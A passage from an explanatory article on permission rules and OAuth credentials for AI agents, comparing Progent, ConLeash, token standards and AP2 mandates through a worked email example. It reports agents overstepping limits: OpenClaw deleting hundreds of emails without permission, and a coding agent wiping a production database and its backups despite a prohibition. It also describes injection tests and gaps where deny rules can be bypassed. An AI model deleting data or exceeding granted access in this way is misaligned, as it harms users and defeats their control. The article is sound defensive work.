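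which means that every call the new rules allow was already allowed under the old ones. Any other revision is an expansion. Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, to tell them apart. It applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions for approval. In the researchers' tests only 6% of revisions were expansions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many of its proper tasks. To imitate a careless user, they had the system approve every expansion automatically. The first draft of the rules, without revisions, reduced the rate to 2.5%. A simpler defence that removed whole tools let more attacks succeed and left the agent completing fewer tasks, because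 it had to either block a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

These figures cover attacks by outsiders, so they don't show how often Progent would stop an agent that goes too far on its own, which is the danger in Dana's case. Progent also can't stop a harmful choice that the rules allow, such as picking an attacker's product from several acceptable ones. And if the user's request is ambiguous, the first draft of the rules may already allow too much.

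Progent also supports general rules that apply to every task. It checks these first and uses the task's own rules only if no general rule decides the call. A task rule therefore can't override a general ban or a general permission. If Dana's company had a general rule that allowed email to anyone, a task rule that let the assistant email only Alice would have no effect.

### Common drafting faults

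The most basic mistake is to define a permission's scope by the tool's name alone. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, point out that a host which remembers only "always allow the email tool" can't distinguish a brochure sent to a customer from private files sent to a stranger. Their own system, ConLeash, offers the user narrower choices. Many products allow more precise rules for built-in tools than for outside ones. Claude Code, for instance, skips any rule in a settings file that combines an MCP tool with a pattern in parentheses. If Dana's email were connected through MCP, her settings file could allow or deny the sending tool but couldn't limit it to Alice. For that she would need a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each call and that could refuse other recipients. Deny and ask rules still apply when a hook approves a call.

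A single verb can also cover actions with very different effects. Li and colleagues give the example of a tool that both lists and deletes files, so permission to list them also permits deleting them. "Manage my files" has the same problem. The `find` command searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it erases whatever it finds. Claude Code therefore still asks about that option in Manual mode, even if the user has allowed `Bash(find *)`. A rule for `Bash(git *)` has no such safeguard and allows every git command, from viewing a project's history to overwriting it.

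Folder settings can also mislead users about what a tool can read. Some hosts let a user "always allow" a search tool within a project folder such as `/project/sales/`. According to Li and colleagues, the folder may determine only when the permission is active. In that case, while the agent works on that project, it can use the tool to search the user's whole home directory without a prompt. To limit what the agent reads, the rule has to restrict the path in the tool call.

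Rules that match text can fail because there are many ways to write the same command. Anthropic warns that a rule meant to restrict the download program `curl` to addresses beginning `http://github.com/` misses the same address with `https`. A permitted address can also redirect to another site. A variation missed by an allow rule usually leads to an extra prompt, but one missed by a deny rule can let the forbidden action through.

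A rule may also cover only some of the ways to reach a resource. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file stops the built-in reading tool and common commands, but not a script that opens the file itself. To block such scripts, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the commands an agent runs. According to University of Vermont guidance for Claude Code users, permission to read overrides a ban on reading in the sandbox's settings, whereas the ban takes priority in ordinary rules. An administrator who copies a pair of ordinary rules into the sandbox's settings, or the reverse, may therefore get the opposite result. Michael and Roesner found a wider gap in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser. They couldn't set any permissions for that browser, and the agent used it to open Gmail, which would have required permission in the ordinary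 chat.

### Technical units and plain consequences

To avoid these faults, people need some knowledge of tools, arguments and paths. Most people lack it, but they know they don't want an assistant to spend their money or delete their photographs. Yan therefore lets people write rules about consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. One rule against deletion can then apply to mail, files and calendars, whatever the tools are called.

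A person or program has to classify each tool by its consequences. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and had three people independently label 120 of them, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. A language model and three simpler methods then labelled the same tools by action, such as reading, sending or deleting. A tool could have several labels, and an exact match required all of them to be right.

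| Method | Exact match | Main action right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with written definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the tool's name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| OAuth-style scopes (read, write, admin) | 16.7% | 75.8% |

Yan had used 20 of these tools to refine the model's instructions, so the fairer estimate is the model's exact agreement on the other 100, which was 69.0%. OAuth-style scopes scored low partly because the measure is strict. A scope like "write" covers several actions, so it produces labels that don't apply. But that breadth is also a problem for a user who wants to permit sending and forbid deleting.

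Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. With the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the program asked about labels in which the model had low confidence, the share of tools that should have been stopped but could run without review fell only to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The model had confidently mislabeled most of the missed tools. When the model labeled ten difficult tools repeatedly, the action labels for five of them changed between runs.

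A 14% miss rate is far too high for a "never" rule. The test also used honest descriptions, and the human labellers saw only each tool's name, description and list of inputs. A tool with a misleading description could do worse damage. Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to be a security boundary on their own.

Rules based on consequences are also broad. A rule about sending covers messages to Alice and Bob alike, and Yan's program labels each tool once, regardless of the arguments in later calls. The breadth of the four categories may be one reason why most participants in Yan's user study chose "ask". Yan suggests narrower rules by recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. For example, after Dana has approved several messages to Alice, the system could offer to allow messages to Alice but keep asking about new recipients.

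The two approaches work best together. Dana could choose "send" and "only to Alice" in plain words, and the host could turn her choice into a condition on the mail tool's recipient. She wouldn't have to write the syntax, and the check wouldn't depend on a model's guess about each message.

### Limits stated only in the prompt

People often state limits by telling the agent what they are. Summer Yue, the Meta AI safety researcher in Yan's account of the deleted mail, did this with OpenClaw in February 2026. She had tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. On her real inbox it deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The instant messages she sent from her phone, described by Krebs on Security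 (2026), didn't stop it, and she had to run to her computer.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the real inbox was too large for the prompts she had used as guardrails, and mentions "compaction effects". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks often replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model continues without that instruction. A small test inbox would probably never have triggered compaction.

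A model can also violate an instruction that is still in its context. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, even though the agent's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, prohibited destructive operations. Nothing outside the model checked the call against that prohibition.

An ask rule for deletion works differently because the host stores it outside the conversation and checks it before each call. The deletion waits for the user's answer even if the model has lost all record of what the user wanted. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where text in a prompt influences what the model attempts but doesn't change what the program allows. If Yue's software had enforced such a rule on every route to her mailbox, the first deletion would have waited for her approval.

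Users can write limits in plain language. ConLeash, for example, converts sentences such as "never send files outside this folder to external recipients" into rules that software can check. The user should still see the converted rule, because the conversion may be wrong.

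## Keeping the limits in the credentials the agent uses

The rules that Claude Code and Progent check stay inside the host, so Dana's mail provider never receives them. If the token that the provider checks allows more than Dana's rule does, the rule protects her only while every request passes through the host.

### From Dana's screen to the mail service

1. **March.** Dana agrees to the sending scope. The provider's authorization server, the part that issues tokens, gives the host an access token and a refresh token.
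2. **About an hour later.** The access token expires. The host sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token. Dana sees nothing, and the host can repeat this for months.
3. **May.** Dana tells the assistant to send `prices-may` to Alice. The host turns this into a rule that names Alice's address and the file.
4. **The tool call.** The assistant writes the call. The host compares it with the rule and sends the request to the mail service with the current access token.
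5. **The service's check.** The mail service confirms that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and includes the sending scope. Then it sends the message.

Bob's address would also pass this check, because the token doesn't specify an allowed recipient. If the assistant runs a script that uses the token directly, or another program copies the token, the host can't apply Dana's rule.

Zhou and Zhang give an example of the same loss. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy correctly records the summary and the recipient. The system then issues a credential for sending mail in general, so the mail service can validate the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

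### A condition for preserving the limits

Zhou and Zhang state what the credentials and checks have to satisfy:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the policy the user approved.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it.
- E(M(P)) is everything those controls allow to happen.
- α translates those effects into the policy's terms, so that a request to a mail server becomes "send this file to this person".
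- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows.

In words, the controls must allow only what the approved policy allows. Dana's policy allows only sending `prices-may` to Alice. If the March token is the only control, the agent can send any file to anyone. It could send the list to Bob, which the policy doesn't allow, so the condition fails even if the token is genuine.

A host that blocks some permitted messages still satisfies the condition, as does a useless host that blocks everything. Satisfying the condition also doesn't show that P matches what Dana wanted. Zhou and Zhang treat that as a separate obligation, and recommend showing the user the limits clearly and recording the version the user approved.

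To restore the missing limits, either the service can check them itself or something else can enforce them before the request reaches the service. A program can verify the result if the policy and the tools' effects are in a simple enough logical form and no request can bypass the controls. The translation α must also include every effect a call might have. For instance, if `team@partner.example` is a mailing list that includes Bob, α has to count Bob as a recipient. For a limit such as "once", the condition has to cover earlier actions as well as the current one.

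A tool's effects can change while its name and arguments stay the same. If Dana's mail tool starts sending attachments to an outside company for virus scanning, that is a new disclosure, which her grant may not cover. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which list what each operation may read, send and change, so that a checker can compare them with the policy. If the contract omitted the scanning company, the checker would miss the disclosure.

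### Putting the recipient in the token

RFC 9396 is a standard that lets an application request something more precise than a scope. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give the example of transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. The application describes what it wants in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A request for Dana's May message might look like this:

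```json
[
  {
    "type": "send_mail",
    "locations": ["https://mail.example/send"],
    "actions": ["send"],
    "identifier": "dana-work-mailbox",
    "recipients": ["alice@partner.example"],
    "attachments": ["prices-may"]
  }
]
```

The standard defines the first four fields, and the mail provider would have to define `recipients` and `attachments`. The authorization server uses the details to ask for Dana's consent. If she agrees, it issues a token tied to those details, and the mail service can compare each message with them. The authorization server must reject any field it doesn't recognize, so if the host misspells `recipients`, it gets an error instead of a token without that limit.

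Under the standard, an object that lists several values in its common fields permits every combination of them. If the provider's own fields worked the same way, an object listing two recipients and two files would permit all four pairings. The host would then need to request two separate objects, one for sending Alice the wholesale list and another for sending Bob only the retail list.

The values must also be known when the application makes the request. This is a poor fit for agents that discover what they need as they work, according to *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. For example, an agent planning a picnic may not learn the price of a park shelter until it has finished several other steps. The draft suggests that the user could approve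 a limit instead, such as $100 for supplies within ten miles, and the server could check each later request against it.

### Exchanging a broad token for a narrower one

The host can get a narrower token without asking Dana again. Under RFC 9396, an application that refreshes its token may ask for less than the user granted, and the original grant stays as it was. If Dana had approved mail to her whole customer list, the host could get a token that only covers mail to Alice before writing to her.

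The authorization server then has to decide whether the new request is for less access. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to compare two such requests, because each service defines its own fields. In one service, permission to write may include permission to read, while in another the two may be separate.

RFC 8693, the 2020 Token Exchange standard, lets a program trade one token for another. Suppose Dana's assistant uses a separate mailing agent to send messages. The assistant presents its token to the authorization server and requests one that lets the mailing agent write to Alice. The new token can name the mailing agent as acting for Dana.

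An exchange narrows authority only if the server requires it. Under the July draft *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the server would check that the new policy is a subset of the old one. Longer chains are harder to check because, according to Chen and colleagues, there is no standard way to combine the names of successive agents so that, for example, a bank could verify every hand-off between the customer and the agent that makes a payment.

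A narrow token also does little to limit an agent that keeps the broad one. An assistant that holds both the March token and a token for Alice can still use the March token to write to Bob. The host should therefore keep the refresh token and the broad access token, and give the agent only the narrow token.

### Asking for more authority when the token falls short

If the assistant had only a token for Alice in June, the mail service would refuse the message to Bob. The host could then ask Dana for the missing permission, which is known as step-up consent. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard form for the refusal so that the application can identify what was missing. In the July framework by Liu and colleagues, the refusal lists the required permissions and constraints, whether the user must consent, and which server can issue the token.

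Step-up consent asks the user for approval only when the agent's token doesn't cover an action. The March token covers the June message, so the message goes through and Dana never sees a consent screen. A valid grant can therefore authorize an irreversible action that no human approved. Chen and colleagues added this problem to their draft in the 25 August revision, calling it "silent execution within a valid grant".

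When a prompt does appear, it may come too late for the user to understand it. In the picnic example, the user asks for a plan on Monday. On Tuesday she gets a request for permission to book parks and write to her calendar, with nothing linking it to the picnic. She may want to know which park the agent chose and what it costs, but she can only grant or deny the request. OAuth has no standard way for the agent to pass the original task to the authorization server. Dana could make a decision about the June message if the prompt asked "Send `prices-june` to Bob?" instead of repeating the question from March, "Allow this assistant to send mail?"

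An agent that controls a browser may be able to press the "Approve" button itself. Chen and colleagues therefore want approval methods that an agent can't imitate, such as a fingerprint scan or a confirmation on the user's phone.

### An intermediary that keeps the credential

If Dana's provider never offers tokens limited by recipient, a separate program can hold the March token and enforce the limit. SUDP's custodian does this, and the user approves a description of the operation in a standard format. MiniScope, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, also places an intermediary between the agent and the service, so the agent never receives a reusable credential.

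This arrangement works with existing coarse scopes, so the provider doesn't have to change anything. The token could still send any message, but the custodian would release only the one to Alice. The arrangement satisfies Zhou and Zhang's condition as long as the assistant has no other route to the mailbox, such as a browser window in which Dana is already logged in.

The custodian is also a risk because it holds broad credentials for every service its users have connected. If a company runs one for thousands of customers, attackers could steal all of those customers' credentials from a single place.

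### The theft of the Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a sales chat product owned by Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The attackers didn't need passwords or new consent, because the tokens already carried the access those companies had given Drift.

This case shows what someone who obtains standing service access can do with it. The customers had connected a chat product to their sales records so that it could do its job. None of them had decided that anyone should export those records in bulk, but the tokens allowed it. The case isn't evidence about overreach, because no agent misread an instruction.

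Chen and colleagues warn that developers who can't get permissions as a task progresses will be tempted to request broad, long-lived ones, which they call "god tokens". Short-lived access tokens limit the damage from a theft, but not if the thief also takes the refresh tokens. DPoP ties a token to a private key that the application holds, so the token is useless without the key, but a thief who breaks into the server where both are stored may get both. DPoP also wouldn't help Dana in June, because it proves which application is using the token, not whether she wants Bob to have the list.

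### Separate requests for operations

Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 would have an agent request permission for a described operation instead of general access to a service. None of them is a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that last at most six months, and the IETF says to cite them only as work in progress.

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a shopping agent, "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The agent turns this into an operation proposal, which includes a rule that software can check, and sends it to the authorization server. On a page it controls, the server shows the user its interpretation of the request: add items under $50 to the cart during the 11 November promotion, until 23:59. If the user confirms, the server registers the rule and issues a token that refers to it and contains a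 signed record of what the user saw and did. The shop's server checks the token and the rule before it carries out the operation.

The agent had to guess that "cheap" meant under $50, and the user can catch a bad guess on the confirmation page. In the draft's design, the software around the language model is trusted but the model isn't, so the model can propose a rule but can't approve it.

The draft's own example also omits a limit. The user agreed only to put items in a cart, but the sample rule allows any transaction of $50 or less. The token's expiry sets the time limit, but the rule doesn't distinguish adding an item from buying it. It would therefore allow a $40 purchase, which falls outside what the user approved under Zhou and Zhang's condition. The sample is an illustration, probably simplified, and the July framework describes a similar rule that does name the action, `add_to_cart`.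 The latest listed version of the operation draft dates from 15 March and expired on 17 September 2026. The July framework, from an overlapping group, has separate specifications for policies, consent records and delegation, and expires on 7 January 2027.

Chen and colleagues distinguish authority to book parks in general from proof that the user approved one park, at $25, on a given date. When a high-impact or irreversible action needs fresh approval, they want that approval tied to the action's actual parameters and verified before the action takes effect. In Dana's case, the parameters would be the June file and Bob's address. The Chen draft sets out requirements but doesn't propose a protocol. Its August revision expires on 26 February 2027.

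*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply or extend existing standards instead of starting with a new design. It is a July draft whose authors include employees of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta.

### Signed authority to buy something

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already distinguishes between approving a purchase and approving limits for a later one. Google developed AP2 and has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. Google announced the donation on 28 April 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The aim is to keep the protocol independent of any one platform, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

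Version 0.2 of AP2 uses signed statements of authority called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate authorizes one specific, finalized checkout.

Suppose Dana needs an office printer.

| | Dana approves the purchase | The assistant buys later within limits |
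|---|---|---|
| **What Dana sees** | One shop's final checkout, with the printer and its price | Her limits: this model, either of two shops, at most $150, by 30 June |
| **What she approves** | Closed checkout and payment mandates | Open checkout and payment mandates |
| **Who approves the final checkout** | Dana | The assistant |
| **What can still vary** | Nothing | The shop, the price and the date, within her limits |

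Two weeks later, one of the shops offers the printer for $145 and issues a signed checkout. The assistant selects the open mandates that fit, then creates closed ones for this checkout and signs them with its own key. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the checkout, links the two closed mandates. According to a guide to the protocol from the company Eco, the open mandates must contain the assistant's public key. Another agent that copied them therefore couldn't produce a matching signature.

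The companies that verify a purchase receive closed mandates in both cases. A closed mandate signed by the assistant shows that the assistant chose this purchase, not that Dana saw the printer. Someone has to compare it with her open mandates to establish that the purchase was within her limits.

AP2 does not specify how to select an open mandate. Suppose Dana has set a $150 limit for a printer but has also signed an open mandate for office equipment up to $500. The $500 mandate doesn't include her printer limit, so the assistant could use it to buy a $300 printer, and every signature would be valid. To prevent double payment, AP2 does forbid an agent from creating overlapping mandates until it receives a receipt reporting an error.

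Purchases suit this kind of control because every checkout already has a seller, a list of items and a price that software can compare with a limit. The text of an email is harder to check this way.

### What narrow tokens cost

A token's lifetime and its breadth create separate risks. A ten-minute token for all of Dana's mail still gives the agent enough time to send Bob the list. A token that only allows sending `prices-may` to Alice would be of little use to a thief, even if it lasted a year. Dana's problem in June is that the token is too broad, so renewing it more often wouldn't help her.

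Each new token requires a request to the authorization server, which usually adds little delay unless a person has to consent. In the July framework, the agent keeps checking with the server until the user answers, so if Dana is on a flight, the task waits. Temporary agents add further delay because, under DPoP, each new one needs a token tied to its own key.

Peng (2026) proposes collecting the scopes for a whole workflow into one request to reduce permission prompts, in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*. That would suit a monthly task whose steps Dana already knows, but it suits the picnic less well. The agent doesn't know on Monday whether it will need to book a park, and asking for that permission just in case would give it authority it may never need.

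One consent can still cover many narrow tokens. Dana could approve her customer list once, and the host could request a separate token for each recipient without prompting her. This would add requests between computers, but Dana would see a new prompt only when a message went beyond what she had approved.

The most serious obstacle is that services have to support these limits. A mail provider would have to define fields for recipients and attachments, explain them on its consent page and check them for every message. Some services don't have an authorization server. Chen and colleagues describe a note-taking service whose users have to copy a long-lived key that gives full access into the agent's settings. Detailed tokens can also become too large for the part of a web request that carries them. The July framework suggests replacing the full policy in the token with a link to it, which may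 require another lookup.

The July framework would let organizations use preconfigured tokens for internal services and reserve consent at the time of use for sensitive operations. This is reasonable if "sensitive" includes bulk reading, since the Drift thieves did their damage by copying data. For Dana, the most practical arrangement is an intermediary on her own computer that holds the March token. It works without her mail provider's help and can send the May message because she instructed it. It would delay the June message until she decides about Bob, and a thief who broke into it would get only her tokens, not those of hundreds of companies.

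## Testing whether an earlier grant covers a new action

An intermediary that holds Dana's token must decide whether something she has already agreed to covers each new call. If it requires an exact match with an earlier call, it will ask her again whenever a filename changes. If it compares only the tool's name, it will let almost anything through. A containment test falls between the two, because it checks whether the whole call lies within the range of actions the grant describes.

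Progent uses containment to compare two versions of its rules. ConLeash, a system by Li and colleagues, runs between the host and its MCP servers and uses containment to compare every new call with what the user has approved so far.

### A call as a four-part summary

Tools describe similar actions in different ways, so ConLeash first translates each call into a common form:

φ = ⟨l_i, l_o, τ, E⟩

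- l_i is the input location, where the data comes from.
- l_o is the output location, where the data goes.
- τ is the sensitivity of the data, either `untainted` (ordinary) or `tainted` (sensitive).
- E is the set of effects: reading, writing, deleting, executing code or starting another process.

Data is tainted if it comes from a path the user has marked as sensitive, or from an earlier operation on tainted data.

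There are six classes of location. `exact` is a single named resource, `parent` is the folder around it, and `local` is anything on the user's computer. `intnet` is an internal network address and `extnet` is the public internet. `ctxt` is the agent's context, the text that the model is working with. The classes have this order, where ⊑ means "is no broader than":

exact ⊑ parent ⊑ local

intnet ⊑ extnet

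`ctxt` is on neither line, so a grant that names it covers only `ctxt`. Sensitivity and effects are sets, and a set is no broader than any set that contains all its members. Permission to read and write therefore covers a call that only reads.

If φ is the new call and φ′ is an existing grant, the grant covers the call under this condition:

φ ⊑ φ′ ⟺ (l_i ⊑ l_i′) ∧ (l_o ⊑ l_o′) ∧ (τ ⊑ τ′) ∧ (E ⊑ E′)

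The symbol ∧ means "and", so all four comparisons must succeed. A grant that is broad in three parts still doesn't cover a call that exceeds it in the fourth.

### Three calls against one grant

Suppose Dana has allowed the assistant to read ordinary files in `/home/dana/prices`, her price-list folder. The assistant then proposes three calls.

| | Input | Output | Sensitivity | Effects | Result |
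|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana's grant** | `parent` | `ctxt` | {untainted} | {read} | |
| **Read `prices-june` in the same folder** | `exact` | `ctxt` | {untainted} | {read} | Covered |
| **Read `/home/dana/tax-return`** | `local` | `ctxt` | {untainted} | {read} | Ask Dana |
| **Delete `prices-april` from the folder** | `exact` | `ctxt` | {untainted} | {delete} | Ask Dana |

The tax return is outside the folder, and `local` is broader than `parent`. If Dana had also marked it as sensitive, the call would fail on sensitivity too, but one failure is enough. The deletion is in the right folder and fails only on its effect. It would fail even if Dana had allowed writing, because ConLeash treats deletion as a separate effect.

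A call can also fail on sensitivity alone. If Dana kept a file of passwords in the price-list folder and marked it as sensitive, ConLeash would ask before letting the assistant read it.

### When several rules apply

Dana's answers build up into a set of allow and deny rules. For each new call, ConLeash finds every rule whose summary contains the call, then keeps those with no narrower rule among the matches. If the remaining rules agree, ConLeash follows them. If they disagree, or if no rule matches, it asks Dana.

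Suppose she has refused to let the assistant read files on her computer but has allowed it to read the price-list folder. Both rules cover a request to read `prices-june`. The folder rule is narrower, so ConLeash permits the call. Claude Code would block it, because its deny rules take precedence over allow rules, however specific they are. Choosing the narrowest rule makes exceptions easy to add, but it also lets a narrow permission override a broad refusal.

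Sometimes neither rule is narrower overall. Dana might have allowed the assistant to read everything in the price-list folder, sensitive or not, but forbidden it to read sensitive files anywhere on her computer. Both rules apply to a sensitive file in that folder. The allow rule covers fewer locations, while the deny rule covers fewer kinds of files. ConLeash can't determine which rule Dana would want to apply, so it asks her.

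Dana can set a limit that has no exceptions by stating it in plain language, such as a ban on emailing certain files to outsiders. Li and colleagues call this an invariant. ConLeash blocks any call it flags as violating an invariant, even if an allow rule permits the call.

Invariants are also useful because containment works better for permissions than for refusals. A grant should cover an action only if it covers all of the action's effects, but one forbidden effect should be enough to block the action. Suppose Dana allows reading, writing and deleting across her computer, then refuses deletion in the price-list folder. If a tool archives a file there by copying it and then deleting the original, it performs all three operations. Her refusal covers only deletion, so under the containment test it doesn't apply and the broad permission does. An invariant could avoid this because it can test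 for a single effect, whatever else the action does.

### Turning one answer into a rule

When ConLeash prompts the user about a call, it offers "always allow" options of different scope. For a request to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the user could allow that file, everything in `lib`, or everything under `src`. The user can also widen one part of the summary, such as the location or the effects, without changing the others, so permission to read a whole folder doesn't become permission to delete from it.

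Li and colleagues describe an ideal version of this step, in which software looks for the smallest set of rules that reproduces all the user's past answers. It would merge permissions to read `main.py` and `utils.py` into one permission to read their folder. But the number of rules is a poor guide to what the user wants. If Dana has said yes to everything so far, a single rule that allows every possible action also reproduces all her answers, and it is just as short as a rule for one folder. Her approvals don't show which actions she would have refused. In practice, ConLeash lists a few candidate rules and lets the user choose, so the software doesn't have to guess how much she meant to allow.

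ConLeash's timing also helps, because it raises the question when there is a particular file or message to generalize from. Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of the rules they set in advance, and Yan suggests that people may be unwilling or unable to turn a preference for deciding case by case into a broad standing rule.

Commercial agents also turn users' answers to permission prompts into rules, but users may not know where a rule applies or how long it lasts. In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command saves a rule for future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Approval for a file change lasts only until the session ends, according to Anthropic.

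*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* rates a saved grant as safest when it covers only an exact command, though this prompts the user more often than a grant that covers a command prefix. However much the grant covers, the host should show the user its scope before saving it, and should save it where the model can't write. On a phone, where the user can't read that description, "always allow" should count as approval for one action only.

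### The setting that separates Alice from Bob

Suppose the assistant's message to Alice in May had triggered a ConLeash prompt, and Dana had chosen "always allow". The assistant was sending one ordinary file to an address on the public internet, so the message's summary would be roughly ⟨exact, extnet, {untainted}, {write}⟩. The June message to Bob would have the same summary, so a grant at this setting would cover it and Dana would see no prompt.

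The four-part summary omits the recipient because it labels every public internet address `extnet`, whether it belongs to a customer or a competitor. It also omits the filename, because `exact` records only that the call concerns one file. Li and colleagues therefore let a grant include a further condition on the actual path or recipient, which they call a refined bound. In one of their examples, a user has approved `/project/src/*` and the agent then tries to access `/project/secrets/*`. Both calls have the same summary, so only the refined bound can block the second.

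Dana's "always allow" could have had any of these widths:

| What the grant in May covers | June list to Alice | June list to Bob at Alice's company | June list to Bob at another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four-part summary only** | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| **Any file in the folder, to any address at `partner.example`** | Sent | Sent | Ask |
| **Any file in the folder, to `alice@partner.example`** | Sent | Ask | Ask |
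| **`prices-may` only, to `alice@partner.example`** | Ask | Ask | Ask |

If Bob works with Alice, only a grant tied to Alice's exact address would cover her and exclude him. The sensitivity label can't distinguish between them because it belongs to the file. If Dana marked the June list as sensitive, ConLeash would ask before sending it to either of them.

In the row that allows any file to Alice, the June list goes to her without a prompt, although Dana's instruction in May was about one list. The test shows that a saved permission covers the call, which isn't evidence that Dana asked for the action. "Allow once" would have matched her instruction better, since it was for a single errand. ConLeash also can't express a limit such as "for today", so a rule Dana saves for convenience in May still applies in June.

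The four parts leave out other limits as well. None of them records an amount, so a $5 purchase and a $5,000 purchase could have the same summary. The order of the network classes is also questionable. Since `intnet` falls under `extnet`, permission to write to the public internet includes permission to write to a company's internal server. That makes sense if the danger is a leak, because data sent to an internal address is less exposed to outsiders, but less so if the call could change the company's payroll records.

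### How ConLeash performed in tests

Li and colleagues built the ConsentBench benchmark from the tools of 13 real MCP servers, including ones for email, files and chat. It contains 984 traces, each a sequence of 2 to 19 tool calls. In 203 traces, the agent stays within what the user has approved. In 640, it exceeds an earlier approval, for example by reading outside an approved folder, and in 141 it violates an invariant.

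ConLeash permitted 98.3% of the benign calls without asking and caught 99.4% of the escalations. It flagged every call that exceeded an earlier approval. The escalations it missed were all violations of invariants, and it caught 341 of those 356 violations. One invariant it couldn't enforce was "never add external attendees to calendar events", because its rule language can't distinguish an internal email domain from an external one.

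Accuracy per call overstates how smoothly a long task runs, because one mistake is enough to interrupt it. In the 40 benign traces that used several servers, ConLeash decided 97.8% of the calls correctly, but 6 of the traces included at least one unnecessary prompt.

The benchmark can't show whether the four-part summary captures what people care about. A language model wrote the traces, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. If the summary omits a difference that matters to a user, the answer key can omit it too. The results do show that the program applies its definition of a boundary consistently to calls it hasn't seen before.

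For a more realistic test, the researchers collected 50 work sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls in these sessions, the researchers labelled 291 as crossing a boundary. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 (95.5%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model rates the risk of each call, detected 6, and a permission to "always allow" the tool detected none. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project's folder deleted another project's folder, and ConLeash identified the deletion as a crossing.

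That comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers labelled the crossings by ConLeash's definition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user has agreed to. The 95.5% is the share of crossings that ConLeash found, so it doesn't show how often the developers would have faced an unnecessary prompt.

In a third evaluation, 16 people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt that offered "allow", "deny" and a tool-wide "always allow". They chose a scoped "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, and the tool-wide version in 13.3% of decisions with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash permitted 41.9% of calls without asking because an earlier answer covered them. Participants' median confidence that later actions would stay within what they had intended was 5 out of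 5 with ConLeash and 3 with the ordinary prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

These results suggest that people will make reusable grants if the grants are narrow enough. That matters because 13 of the 16 participants had said before the study that they used "always allow" simply to make prompts go away. The study was small, though, and each session was a video call of about an hour with a researcher, so participants may have been more attentive than usual. Choosing a scoped grant also doesn't show that someone will refuse when the agent later tries to exceed it. One task had the agent send a project update to a client's staff, as the user had asked, and then email confidential revenue figures to two outsiders. ConLeash can interrupt at that point, but protection still depends on the user's answer.

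### Errors in translating the call

The containment check is ordinary logic and always gives the same result for the same summaries, but a language model writes those summaries. ConLeash rejects any label that isn't on its list, though a permitted label can still be wrong. If the model mislabels a file in Dana's home directory as `parent`, the check applies its logic correctly to the wrong label and lets the assistant read the file under her folder grant.

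Most errors in the benchmark were needless prompts, which occurred when the model gave a later call a broader summary than it had given a similar call the user had already approved. Li and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only with respect to the summaries. These summaries are the model's best guesses and can leave out an effect of the call. Translating a call into a summary plays the same role as α in Zhou and Zhang's condition for credentials.

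Application developers could write the translation instead. In AC4A, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, each application supplies functions that use a call's operation and arguments to determine which permissions it needs. The model no longer has to infer the permissions, but someone has to write these functions for every application and keep them up to date.

The model is also slow. It took 4.69 seconds to summarize a call, while the containment check took 8.2 milliseconds. In a task with twenty calls, the summaries alone would take about a minute and a half. Li and colleagues suggest preparing and storing translations in advance, which should work best for calls that follow a familiar pattern.

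### Calls that are harmless one at a time

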